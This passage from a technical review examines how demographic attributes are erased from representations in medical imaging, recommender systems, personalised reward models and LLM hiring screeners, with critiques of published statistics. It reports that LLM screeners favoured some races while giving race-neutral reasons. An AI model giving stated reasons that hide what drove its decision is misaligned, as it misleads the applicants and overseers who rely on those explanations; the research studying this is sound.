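To vary the strength of the association, the researchers used CelebA, which contains 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. They tested 85 pairs of attributes on four general image encoders. The association was strongest when W was smiling and Z was high cheekbones (β = 0.68), and β was close to zero for the weakest pair.

After LEACE, attacks among people with the same task label had an average AUROC between 0.86 and 0.90, depending on the encoder. LEACE left 92% to 97% of the above-chance score. Attacks on the whole population did about as well, with an average difference of 0.003, so an ordinary test with a neural network would have found most of these leaks. The difference grew with the association but averaged no more than 0.01 in the most strongly associated third of the pairs. Testing within task labels mattered far more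 for the chest tubes, where β was 0.77.

The benefit of TC-LEACE also depended on the strength of the association. In the most strongly associated third, it avoided about two thirds of the linear classifier's loss on pairs of images that differ in the attribute. In the middle third it made almost no difference, and in the weakest third it was slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it can remove two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running 12 tests, so one of their main hypotheses failed on these data. Using only measurements made before erasure, the formula for predicting the classifier's loss accounted for 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs, so a hospital could estimate the damage before choosing an eraser.

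### Fairness at new hospitals

Removal has worked better when the goal is fair diagnosis. In the largest study, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a dataset collected in Boston, across four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes and six training methods. One method was gradient reversal, the adversarial technique used in the tweet experiments.

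A logistic regression was trained to predict the attribute from each network's frozen representation. The gap between two groups was the difference in how often the network missed a disease or wrongly declared a patient healthy. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising healthy patients and 0.59 for sex in detecting a pneumothorax.

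They also tested the networks on five datasets from other hospitals, for 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. Fairness in Boston was a poor predictor of fairness elsewhere. For five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps at the other hospitals. Choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the one that was fairest in Boston. Of the six training methods, gradient reversal produced the smallest average gap at the other hospitals.

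These results are weaker than their p-values suggest. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁷ for the advantage of gradient reversal over ordinary training. A rank test on 42 settings cannot produce a value that small, so the test must have treated the 1,000 random resamples of those settings as separate observations. The correlations also do not prove that demographic information caused the gaps, because the networks differed in other ways and, as the researchers acknowledge, a network may encode an attribute without using it. When the task was to recognise healthy patients, the fairer networks' predicted probabilities also matched the true rates less evenly across groups.

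*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* tests this more directly by comparing classifiers trained on the same embeddings before and after erasure. It used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together. The classifiers wrongly called patients healthy at different rates in the under-40 group and the reference age group. Erasure reduced this difference from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with BiomedCLIP embeddings and from 13.6 to 10.1 points with RAD-DINO embeddings. Diagnostic AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. But a neural network could still predict sex from the RAD-DINO embeddings after erasure, with an AUROC of 0.994.

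Erasure in that study also did not prevent membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a patient's record was in a classifier's training data. The attack's AUROC against a neural network trained on RAD-DINO embeddings was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 afterwards. Replacing the neural network with a linear classifier lowered the AUROC to 0.694 without making the diagnoses less accurate.

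Newer training methods also aim for partial removal. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) reports a 59% reduction in demographic structure with only a slight loss of diagnostic performance. Sun, Li and Sun designed this measure themselves, and it does not show what a trained attacker could recover.

Complete removal might be worse for fairness than partial removal. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) compared removal across all patients with removal among patients who share a diagnosis. If disease rates differ between groups, complete removal across all patients makes equal error rates impossible for any useful classifier. The researchers tested both approaches on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, after deleting some positive cases from one group to widen the difference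 in rates. The table shows one tabular dataset, Dutch, and one X-ray task, detecting edema (fluid in the lungs).

| Data and training | Attribute AUROC | Gap in error rates | Task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch: ordinary | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Dutch: removal across everyone | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Dutch: removal within task labels | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Edema: ordinary | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
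| Edema: removal across everyone | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Edema: removal within task labels | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.83 |

Removal across everyone was almost complete on the Dutch data and made the error rates much less equal, whereas on the X-rays it was incomplete and made them more equal. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found benefits because their methods had failed to remove the attribute. The table fits this explanation, but the two datasets also differ in many other ways, including how much disease or outcome rates vary between the groups.

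They also prove that removal within each diagnosis still works if disease rates change, provided that the images for each diagnosis and group stay the same. Removal across all patients has no such guarantee. The proof does not apply at new hospitals, where different equipment and patients change the images, so it is not a reason to prefer removal within diagnoses there. Yang and colleagues had also tested an adversarial version of removal within diagnoses and found that ordinary gradient reversal gave smaller gaps.

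## Gender and age in recommender systems trained on user behaviour

Streaming services and online shops use recommender systems to predict what each user will want next. Many of these systems learn only from behaviour, such as clicks, plays and ratings, but an attacker can often infer a user's gender and age from the vector that the system computes for that user.

### From a viewing history to a user vector

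A service with 3,000 films can record a user's history as a list x of 3,000 numbers, with a 1 for each film the user has watched and a 0 for every other film. MultVAE, a widely used recommender, encodes x as a much shorter vector h, then decodes h into a probability for every film. Training lowers this loss:

L(rec) = −Σ xᵢ log pᵢ + β KL

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of film i, so the first term is small when the films the user watched get high probabilities. The encoder outputs a normal distribution, from which h is sampled during training. The KL term, with weight β, penalises differences between this distribution and a standard normal one.

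Because h is so short, the encoder has to record broad patterns of taste, and some of these differ between women and men. Weak tendencies add up, as with the clues in a CV. Suppose 50 films each attract 30% of women and 20% of men, and another 50 each attract 20% of women and 30% of men. A guess at a user's gender based on one film would be right only 55% of the time, but a guess based on all 100 would be right about 88% of the time if viewings of different films are independent within each gender.

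### An adversary inside the recommender

In *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022) used gradient reversal to train MultVAE against an adversary that predicts gender from the vector h. After this training, they trained a new attacker on the resulting vectors.

The experiments used two datasets, one of films and one of music. MovieLens-1M contains about a million ratings of 3,416 films by 6,040 users, 72% of whom are men. The music dataset contains 2.8 million listening records covering 99,639 tracks and 19,972 users, 78% of whom are men. The table gives the attacker's balanced accuracy, for which chance is 50%. It also gives NDCG, which measures the quality of the top ten recommendations, with more credit for relevant items near the top and a perfect score of 1.

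| Training | Films: attacker | Films: NDCG | Music: attacker | Music: NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary, best version | 70.7% | 0.621 | 71.7% | 0.211 |
| No adversary, last version | 69.3% | 0.591 | 71.7% | 0.206 |
| Adversary | 57.2% | 0.593 | 60.9% | 0.206 |

Adversarial training removed about two thirds of the attacker's above-chance accuracy on films and half of it on music. As with the tweets, new attackers consistently outperformed the adversaries used in training. On films, the adversary's accuracy fell close to 50% at settings where new attackers could still recover gender.

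Recommendation quality fell by 4.5% on films and 2.4% on music, compared with the best version of the ordinary recommender. Ganhör and colleagues attribute most of this loss to how they chose the versions to compare. Both recommenders made their best recommendations early in training and then began to overfit, but the adversary needed many more passes through the data to take effect. The loss disappears when the comparison is with an ordinary recommender trained to the end. However, a service that wants the protection still has to train for that long, and will see the full loss in quality unless it finds a way to prevent the overfitting.

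### Removing gender and age together

In *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders*, Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues (2024) trained the same recommender against a gender adversary and an age adversary at once. They used MovieLens-1M and a smaller music dataset of 8,663 users. The attackers received the encoder's output without the random noise added in training. For age, the table gives the attacker's average error as a percentage of the age scale, so a larger error means better removal.

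| Adversaries | Films: gender | Films: age error | Films: NDCG | Music: gender | Music: age error | Music: NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 14.5% | 0.627 | 67.0% | 4.3% | 0.475 |
| Gender only | 59.1% | 14.5% | 0.612 | 53.0% | 4.3% | 0.465 |
| Age only | 69.3% | 17.1% | 0.625 | 68.0% | 4.4% | 0.474 |
| Both, tuned for gender | 57.1% | 16.9% | 0.612 | 52.8% | 4.3% | 0.459 |
| Both, tuned for age | 59.0% | 17.1% | 0.611 | 53.4% | 4.4% | 0.468 |

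Removing age alone left gender almost as easy to recover as before, and removing gender alone did not make age harder to recover. Training against both adversaries seems to hide gender slightly better than training against one, but the difference on films is 2 percentage points, and results varied by nearly 6 points between test groups. The joint method also had more chances to produce a low score, because it was tested with 25 combinations of weights, while the gender adversary alone was tested with five. Raising the weight on gender above 600 made gender easier to recover again.

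The age results are hard to judge because Escobedo and colleagues do not report the error from always guessing a typical age. If the film percentages refer to the 60-year scale they used, the attacker's error grew from about 8.7 to 10.3 years. The error barely changed on music. The researchers suggest that musical taste may depend less on users' declared age. If so, even the undefended vectors might have contained little information about age to remove.

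### Filters that a user could switch on

Some recommenders learn a vector for each user and each film directly, without an encoder. Training adjusts the numbers in these vectors until they predict the known ratings. Users with similar ratings end up with similar vectors, so gender can be predicted from them in much the same way.

Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, imagined giving users of a recommender system a button labelled "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies". They trained a small filter network for each of gender, age and occupation. If a user wants several attributes ignored, the system averages the outputs of their filters. Each training step picks a random combination of attributes and trains the filters against one adversary per attribute, each of which receives the averaged vector.

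On MovieLens-1M, a new attacker predicted gender from the original vectors with an AUROC of 0.712. It scored 0.532 when the system had been trained to remove gender alone, and 0.511 with all three filters. Both scores are close to chance, but the test covered only about 600 users, so the standard error is nearly 0.03. The attackers may also have been weak. For age, the attacker on the filtered vectors scored 0.313, below the 0.367 from always guessing the largest age group. That attacker was a nine-layer network trained on about 5,400 users, and Bose and Hamilton used attackers with the same design as the adversaries.

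The typical error in predicted ratings rose from 0.865 to 1.01 stars, an increase of about 17%, though Bose and Hamilton describe the loss as roughly 10%.

They also tested the method on Reddit, where the system had to predict which communities a user would comment in while hiding whether the user had commented in certain others. With 20 to 50 communities to hide, attackers averaged AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.57 on combinations of these communities that had not occurred in training. The method failed on Freebase, a database of facts about people and things, where the attributes to hide were types of entry such as "award nominee". Attackers still scored 0.77 to 0.81, down from 0.97 to 0.99, although the average rank of the correct answer worsened from 285 to 542. The researchers suggest that these types are very relevant to the facts the system has to predict.

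### Taste as both task and proxy

The Freebase result points to a difficulty that all recommenders share. They predict users' behaviour, which also reveals gender. This is less of a problem for a chest X-ray classifier, because most of what an image reveals about race is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

MultVAE is an extreme case because its training target is its own input. If the decoder could reconstruct the history x perfectly from h, then h would contain everything that x reveals about gender. Any encoder that hides gender therefore has to lose some information about what people watched. Removal within task labels, which preserved more diagnostic information in the chest X-rays, does not help here because the label is the entire history, and two users with the same history get the same distribution for h whatever their gender. There is therefore no conditional leakage to remove, and all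 the leakage is the kind that Stadler and colleagues call fundamental.

In practice, a service only needs to predict what a user will watch next, so the vector h can omit much of the user's viewing history. But the limit Zhao and Gordon proved applies to each film separately. If women and men enjoy a film at different rates, yes-or-no predictions about it from a gender-free vector must include some errors.

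The losses in the MultVAE experiments were much smaller than this might suggest. One reason is that the adversaries removed only part of the attribute. Another is that tastes vary widely among women and among men, and a recommender can use that variation without information about anyone's gender. It also has to find only ten good films, so it can often replace one whose appeal differs between women and men with another the user would like about as much.

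Reducing differences between groups can even improve recommendations. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) reports a method that reduced differences and improved recommendations on MovieLens-1M, in a test where the system did not receive the user's gender. But the paper measured how much the recommendations differed between women and men, which is a weaker test for leakage than an attack on the user vectors.

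### Leakage through the recommendations

A user vector h normally stays inside the company, but others, such as someone who shares the account, may see the recommendations. If the system computes a list from h alone, the list cannot reveal more about gender than h does. The debiased vectors still leaked gender, so the lists might too. Many services also leave out films the user has already seen. This filtering uses the viewing history directly, so the missing films could reveal gender even if h did not.

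Ganhör and colleagues attacked the vectors but not the recommendation lists. Bose and Hamilton came closer to testing the output by comparing the average ratings their system predicted for women and for men on each film. Their filters greatly reduced the difference. Even equal averages wouldn't rule out a leak, because an attacker can combine a user's predicted ratings for many films.

In *Gender In Gender Out*, Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022) trained a classifier to predict gender from each user's top 50 recommendations, which came from an ordinary recommender with no erasure. They measured the classifier's F1 score, averaged over women and men. Even when the recommender had never received gender, the classifier scored 0.486 and 0.496 on two film datasets and 0.494 on a music dataset. Always guessing the larger group scored between 0.367 and 0.420.

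Slokom and colleagues conclude that the lists contain a weak signal, but their baseline, always guessing "man", is easy to beat because it gets an F1 score of zero for women. A program that guessed "woman" at random, as often as women occur in the data, would score about 0.50, slightly more than the trained classifier. The gender results are therefore compatible with no leak. For age, with seven groups as in their description of the data, always guessing the largest group could score at most 0.14, but they report 0.17 and 0.18 for this baseline.

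*Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2026) provides better evidence of a leak. An attacker inferred gender from lists of recommended films, and the attacker's success fell as the researchers replaced recommendations with randomly chosen films. Shuffling a list also lowered it slightly. Using random films also has a drawback, because they hide gender by making the list less useful.

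### Recommenders built on language models

Newer recommenders give a user's history to a language model as text and ask it what the user would like next. In *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, Cui, Wang and Ning (2026) tried to erase gender, age and occupation from the model's vector for the whole prompt. They used a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and user histories from MovieLens-1M.

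Their method adds 4,096 nonlinear features to the vector and then runs INLP, the repeated projection developed for word vectors, on the result. A small neural network's AUROC for predicting gender fell from 0.719 to 0.509. Removing gender alone also made the recommender less accurate. When choosing among 100 films, it picked the right one 39.7% of the time, down from 58.0%. When the researchers removed all three attributes and added small trainable components to restore accuracy, the recommender was right 56.1% of the time, and the average AUROC was within 0.002 of chance.

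These results need to be checked with an independent attack, because Cui and colleagues use the same test to decide when to stop training: they repeat the erasure whenever a network of this kind predicts the attributes too well. The method also keeps only the part of the projection that acts on the original coordinates. Suppose the classifier inside INLP gives a weight of 0.8 to an original coordinate and 0.6 to one of the added features. The kept part multiplies the original coordinate by 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which an attacker can undo by dividing by 0.36. In general, this step shrinks directions without deleting them. The components that restore accuracy could also bring the attributes back, since they are trained only to predict the next film.

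Erasing a direction inside a language model can also make its recommendations more sensitive to gender. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of prompts with the same history, one describing the user as a woman and the other as a man. They then projected out a gender direction in the five layers most sensitive to gender. The table shows how much the two recommendation lists differed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

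| Model and items | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.400 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.381 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.359 | 0.764 |

In Qwen3-32B, the distance between the vectors for the two prompts shrank by a factor of almost eight, while the difference between the lists more than doubled. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between fairness inside the model and fairness in its output. A simpler explanation is that the projection damaged the model, so that any small change in wording would have altered the list. Either way, a smaller distance between the vectors is weak evidence about the recommendations. The prompts also state the user's gender, so the experiment does not test whether erasure hides a gender inferred from taste.

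### Reward models fitted to individual people

Developers of language models collect human feedback by showing people two answers and asking which is better. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Most reward models represent an average person, but some now learn a vector for each individual. In its simplest form, the score that user u would give to an answer a is

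r(u,a) = h(u) · f(a)

where f(a) lists features of the answer and h(u) says how much the user cares about each. Recommenders that predict film ratings from user and film vectors work in a similar way.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) learns such a model from choices labelled with anonymous rater IDs. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) found that fewer than ten answers from a new user were enough to predict that user's choices considerably better than a shared reward model could. If preferences about answers differ by gender or age, these vectors could leak those attributes for the same reason that film vectors do. The attacks on recommenders could be used to test this. *FedAU2* (2025), for example, assumes an attacker who knows the gender of 20% of users, perhaps because they volunteered it, and tries to infer it for the rest.

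A system can still model individuals after their ID numbers are deleted. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) describes a method that learned different users' preferences in simulated control tasks without knowing which choices came from the same person. In one task, it predicted 93.5% of new choices correctly, compared with 54.7% for a single shared reward model. In another, the gap was much smaller, at 77.9% compared with 76.3%.

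Differential privacy, another common protection for people who give feedback, adds noise so that the trained model depends very little on any one contribution. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) applies it to single comparisons, and *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) applies it to everything one person contributes. Neither guarantee stops a model from learning a preference that thousands of women share, because removing any one woman's data would barely change the pattern. The model can then recognise that pattern in a new user's choices.

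Removing demographic information from reward models might reduce accuracy only slightly. In *P-GenRM* (2026), a language model predicted which answers users would prefer with 62.4% accuracy without any information about them, and 63.3% when given basic facts such as age and gender. However, this comparison doesn't test whether demographics can be inferred from preferences. Gender may be a poor predictor of any single choice but still be easy to infer from a hundred choices, as it is from data on a hundred films.

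## Race and gender in language models that screen job applicants

Changing the name on a CV can reveal whether a screener's decisions depend on race or gender. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran this test on large language models instructed to screen candidates. They then edited race and gender in the models' internal vectors and ran the test again.

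### Bias that appears with realistic details

The experiments used real CVs from information technology, about 110 in most runs. Each CV came in four versions, with names and pronouns that suggested a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man. The model was asked whether the candidate should get an interview and answered yes or no. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of fairness principles.

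Such instructions worked in this simple setting, as they had in earlier studies. Averaged over the four instructions, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was at most 2 percentage points in four open models, whose internal vectors anyone can edit. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details to the prompt, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, Mistral Small 24B accepted Black candidates 11.6 points more often than White candidates with the same CVs, up from 1.9 points. The gaps in three commercial models, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, ranged from 6.6 to 8.9 points. Most gender gaps were smaller, and they favoured women.

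The gap shrank when the commercial models had to give a short reason before answering. Karvonen and Marks report no measurable bias in this condition, although GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by nearly 4 points. When told to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models showed gaps of 4.6 to 7.7 points. They never mentioned race or gender in their stated reasons, even for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its answer when the name changed. It accepted Tamika Williams for her technical fundamentals and leadership, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same CV, for lacking modern technology experience. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reused these CVs to search for biases that models leave out of their reasoning. It also found some race and gender effects that models did mention.

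No instruction worked reliably. Mistral's race gap was 4.1 points under an instruction that forbade discrimination in favour of or against disadvantaged groups, and 13 to 15 under the other three. But GPT-4o had a gap of 7.1 points under the same instruction and only 1.3 under the short legal reminder. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was causing the bias, but deleting it made little difference.

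High acceptance rates in the simple setting may explain part of the change. The open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates there, so few CVs were close enough to the borderline for a name to matter. If scores follow a bell curve and one group's names add a quarter of a standard deviation, the gap is about 2 points when 95% of the other group pass and about 10 points when 50% pass. This doesn't explain the whole change, because the preference that would produce Gemma-3 12B's 10.3-point gap with Meta's details should have produced a gap of about 5 points in the simple setting, where the model slightly favoured White candidates instead.

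The direction of the bias also varies between studies. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, submitted 24,024 pairs of applications to each of 14 models and found that the direction had reversed between model generations. Models that favoured Black-sounding names also tended to favour female names, and the only model that favoured White-sounding names also favoured male names. In a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, cited in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks from human employers than otherwise identical CVs with Black-sounding names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes scoring in favour of women as widespread, but suggests that the direction may depend on how the task and the job description are worded.

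### Moving every candidate to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks looked for directions that represent race and gender in the open models. They used a separate set of machine-written decision scenarios, published by Tamkin and colleagues in 2023, in which the person's race and gender vary. At each layer, they averaged the model's vectors for each group, took the difference between the averages, and divided each coordinate by its standard deviation σ:

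u = (μ(White) − μ(Black)) / σ, rescaled to length 1

They then found the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along u, and moved every vector v to that point:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

They did the same for gender, and applied both edits to every token at every layer while the model processed the prompt and generated its answer. They did not change the model's weights. Because the edit treats both groups alike, it should work whichever group the model favours.

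Moving vectors to the midpoint changes them less than setting their position to zero, as ordinary projection does. If the two groups' average positions are 51 and 49, moving every vector to 50 changes a typical one by about 1, while setting the position to zero changes it by about 50. In early trials, setting it to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The table shows percentage-point gaps in interview rates with Meta's details, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers mean higher rates for Black or female candidates.

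| Model | Race: before edit | Race: after edit | Gender: before edit | Gender: after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 |

The edit also worked when the prompt included General Motors' details and asked for only the top 10% of candidates, cutting average race gaps from between 2.5 and 5.7 points to less than 0.6. Karvonen and Marks say the remaining bias is always below 2.5%, but this is true only of the averages, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel. The edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another. Each of these figures comes from about 440 decisions, so some of the variation is probably noise.

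A candidate's college can also suggest race. In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line about membership of a college's alumni network. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, to signal Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory to signal White ones. Before the edit, all four models favoured the historically Black colleges, by 2.3 to 7.6 points. Afterwards, the average gaps ranged from 1.0 point in their favour to 2.1 points against them. Colleges also differ in prestige, so the original gap might not have been about race. The researchers respond that a race direction computed from unrelated scenarios would be unlikely to remove a preference based on something else.

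### The cost of the edit

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the edit lowered Mistral's score by 0.1 points, Gemma-2's by 0.5, Gemma-3 27B's by 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B's by 3.7. The edit could also change a model's overall acceptance rate. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of both after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. That explanation fits Mistral, where the acceptance rate for Black candidates fell to roughly the rate for White candidates, but not Gemma-3 12B, where both rates rose well above either earlier rate.

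An exam score is weak evidence of whether a model still picks good candidates, and the CVs had no record of who would do the job well. The prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions. The researchers tested only two racial groups and two genders, and they could not edit the commercial models. They did not train an attacker on the edited vectors or train a model further after the edit. The experiment therefore shows how the edit affected these decisions, but not how much information about race and gender remained afterwards.

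Some information about race and gender probably survived, even for linear probes. LEACE prevents linear probes from recovering an attribute by making the groups' averages equal. Dividing by the standard deviations σ turns the removed direction u away from the line that joins the averages, so removing u leaves them unequal. Suppose the averages differ by (2, 2) and the standard deviations are (1, 2). Then u points along (2, 1), and removing it leaves a difference of (−0.4, 0.8), which a new linear probe could use.

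### What later layers read

The edit can equalise decisions without hiding race because the model's later layers keep the weights they learned before the edit, whereas an attacker can train new weights on the edited vectors to detect race from any information that remains.

In an invented model, the last vector before a decision contains a candidate's skill s and three coordinates that are each 1 or −1. The first, x₁, is 1 for Black candidates and −1 for White ones. The other two reveal nothing separately, but their product x₂x₃ is also 1 for Black candidates and −1 for White ones. The model interviews a candidate if this score is high enough:

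s + 0.2x₁

Setting x₁ to 0 for everyone makes the score equal to s, so race no longer affects who gets an interview. An attacker can still recover race every time by multiplying x₂ by x₃. The final layer does not do this because its weights exclude x₂ and x₃ from the decision.

A real model might already use some combination like x₂x₃, and then editing x₁ would leave part of the bias in place. Only testing the model's decisions can rule that out. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) likewise argues that changing a representation in a language model reduces bias only if that representation helps cause the biased behaviour. In the small language model it studied, changing gender in the input word vectors affected bias in later tasks.

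### Bias that returns with a new final layer

A classifier's decisions can also improve without any change to its representations. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained RoBERTa to predict occupations from the biographies in Bias in Bios. They debiased the training data in three ways. Subsampling discards biographies until each occupation has equal numbers of women and men, oversampling repeats biographies until the numbers are equal, and scrubbing deletes first names and words such as "she" and "husband".

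Compression measures how easily a probe can learn gender. The probe predicts gender for one batch of biographies at a time, after training on the earlier batches, and each prediction adds a penalty of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Compression is the total penalty for pure guessing divided by the probe's total penalty, so higher values mean that gender is easier to extract.

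The table measures biased behaviour by a correlation across occupations, which is high if the classifier recognises women more reliably than men in mostly female occupations and men more reliably in mostly male ones. After the first measurement, the researchers froze RoBERTa and trained a new final layer on the original data.

| Training data | Compression | Bias | Bias with new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
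| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling more than halved the bias but barely changed how easily a probe could extract gender, and most of the bias returned with the new final layer. In another experiment, the researchers froze RoBERTa from the start and trained only a final layer on subsampled data. The bias was 0.15, although the representations were identical to the ordinary model's.

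Orgad and colleagues conclude that high compression reveals superficial debiasing, but their results support this only in part. The new final layers learned from data in which gender and occupation were correlated, so some of the bias that returned came from the data. After retraining, the scrubbed model was also as biased by this measure as the subsampled one, despite its much lower compression. Across all the occupation models, compression accounted for 5% of the variation in the measure before retraining and 30% afterwards. In a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, it accounted for 82% of the variation in one measure of bias before retraining and 71% afterwards.

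### Better predictions from more biased representations

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found cases in which debiasing made a bias easier to extract. They studied non-social biases in models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often predict that it does merely because the two sentences share words. The debiasing methods train a weak model to make these mistakes, then give less weight to examples that the weak model gets right.

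On one dataset, ordinary BERT correctly rejected 39% of test pairs in which all the words overlapped but the second sentence did not follow from the first. The most successful debiasing methods raised this to about 75%. A linear probe also became better at detecting word overlap, with compression rising from 3.2 to almost 5. Making one method more aggressive increased compression further. In six of seven combinations of dataset and bias, methods that predicted the difficult pairs better tended to have higher compression. However, each correlation rests on only six to eight models, and on another dataset two methods improved predictions while lowering compression.

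This pattern may arise because a model has to detect word overlap in order to discount it. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that easier extraction is not necessarily bad but worry that social biases could behave the same way. The results for gender are mixed. In the occupation experiment, oversampling raised compression and scrubbing lowered it. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) tested methods that had reduced bias on standard benchmarks. Training BERT-large from the beginning on text with gendered words swapped reduced the final layer's compression for gender from 23.1 to 12.0, but doing this training later reduced it only to 20.3. In the smaller BERT-base, a method based on randomly switching off units raised it from 23.5 to 24.6.

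### Should recoverable information count as bias?

One position is that only the effect on decisions matters. Applicants lose interviews because of decisions, so a vector that reveals their gender to an attacker does them no harm if the screener ignores that information. Almost every useful encoder lets someone recover gender, so a successful attack does not distinguish a fair screener from an unfair one. Complete erasure can also make the model worse at its task. Karvonen and Marks take this approach, aiming to stop race and gender from influencing interview decisions while accepting that the model may still represent both.

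Other researchers consider recoverable information a standing risk. Orgad and colleagues warn that developers who reuse a debiased model for a new task may get unexpected biases. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count strongly encoded gender as bias in itself, because a model could use it in a later decision. Tests of decisions also cover only the situations that testers thought of. The strongest evidence of this limit comes from Karvonen and Marks, who found that models passed the simple test but failed once the prompt named a real company.

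Which side is right depends largely on who controls the rest of the system. A company can reasonably rely on its screener's decisions if it keeps the screener unchanged and tests it on its own prompts, but a provider that publishes an encoder can't rely on them because other people will train new layers on the encoder.

### After further training

The seriousness of the risk depends on how later training changes a model, and the evidence is mixed. In *RobustDebias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) observe that ordinary fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on data for a particular task, often amplifies social biases. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) concludes that biases become entrenched during initial training and persist through fine-tuning. But when Zakizadeh and Pilehvar fine-tuned several models to predict occupations, gender became much harder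 to extract, in many cases harder than from a network that started with random weights. They suggest that much of the remaining bias may come from the new final layer.

In *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization*, Masoudian, Frohman and colleagues (2024) added small layers to a version of BERT that others had already debiased for gender, and trained those layers for two new tasks. New attackers recovered gender with the following balanced accuracy.

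| Task | Ordinary BERT | Debiased BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation, from biographies | 67.0% | 64.5% |
| Mention, from PAN16 tweets | 70.7% | 73.7% |

The earlier debiasing therefore gave little protection on the biographies and none on the tweets, though it was meant to make predictions fairer rather than to hide gender. Part of the leak in the tweets may be specific to PAN16, whose gender clues did not carry over to other samples.

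Masoudian and colleagues propose debiasing during each new round of training. Their method needs no gender or race labels, because it pulls the vectors of all examples with the same task label towards a common centre, which leaves less room to encode any other attribute. With BERT, it lowered attackers' accuracy at predicting gender from 67.0% to 59.2% in the biographies, and at predicting race from 93.3% to 66.7% in tweets labelled for hate speech. Task accuracy changed by less than 2 points. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) likewise recommends debiasing the data at every stage of fine-tuning and deployment.

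A direct test of the hiring edit would be to fine-tune one of the open models on a company's past decisions, keep the edit in place, and repeat the experiment with changed names. Past decisions that favoured one group would reward the model for using any clue to race or gender that the edit had not removed. In the invented model, the final layer could learn to use x₂x₃, and the bias would return even with x₁ fixed at 0.

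## The proposal to build advanced AI without models of humans

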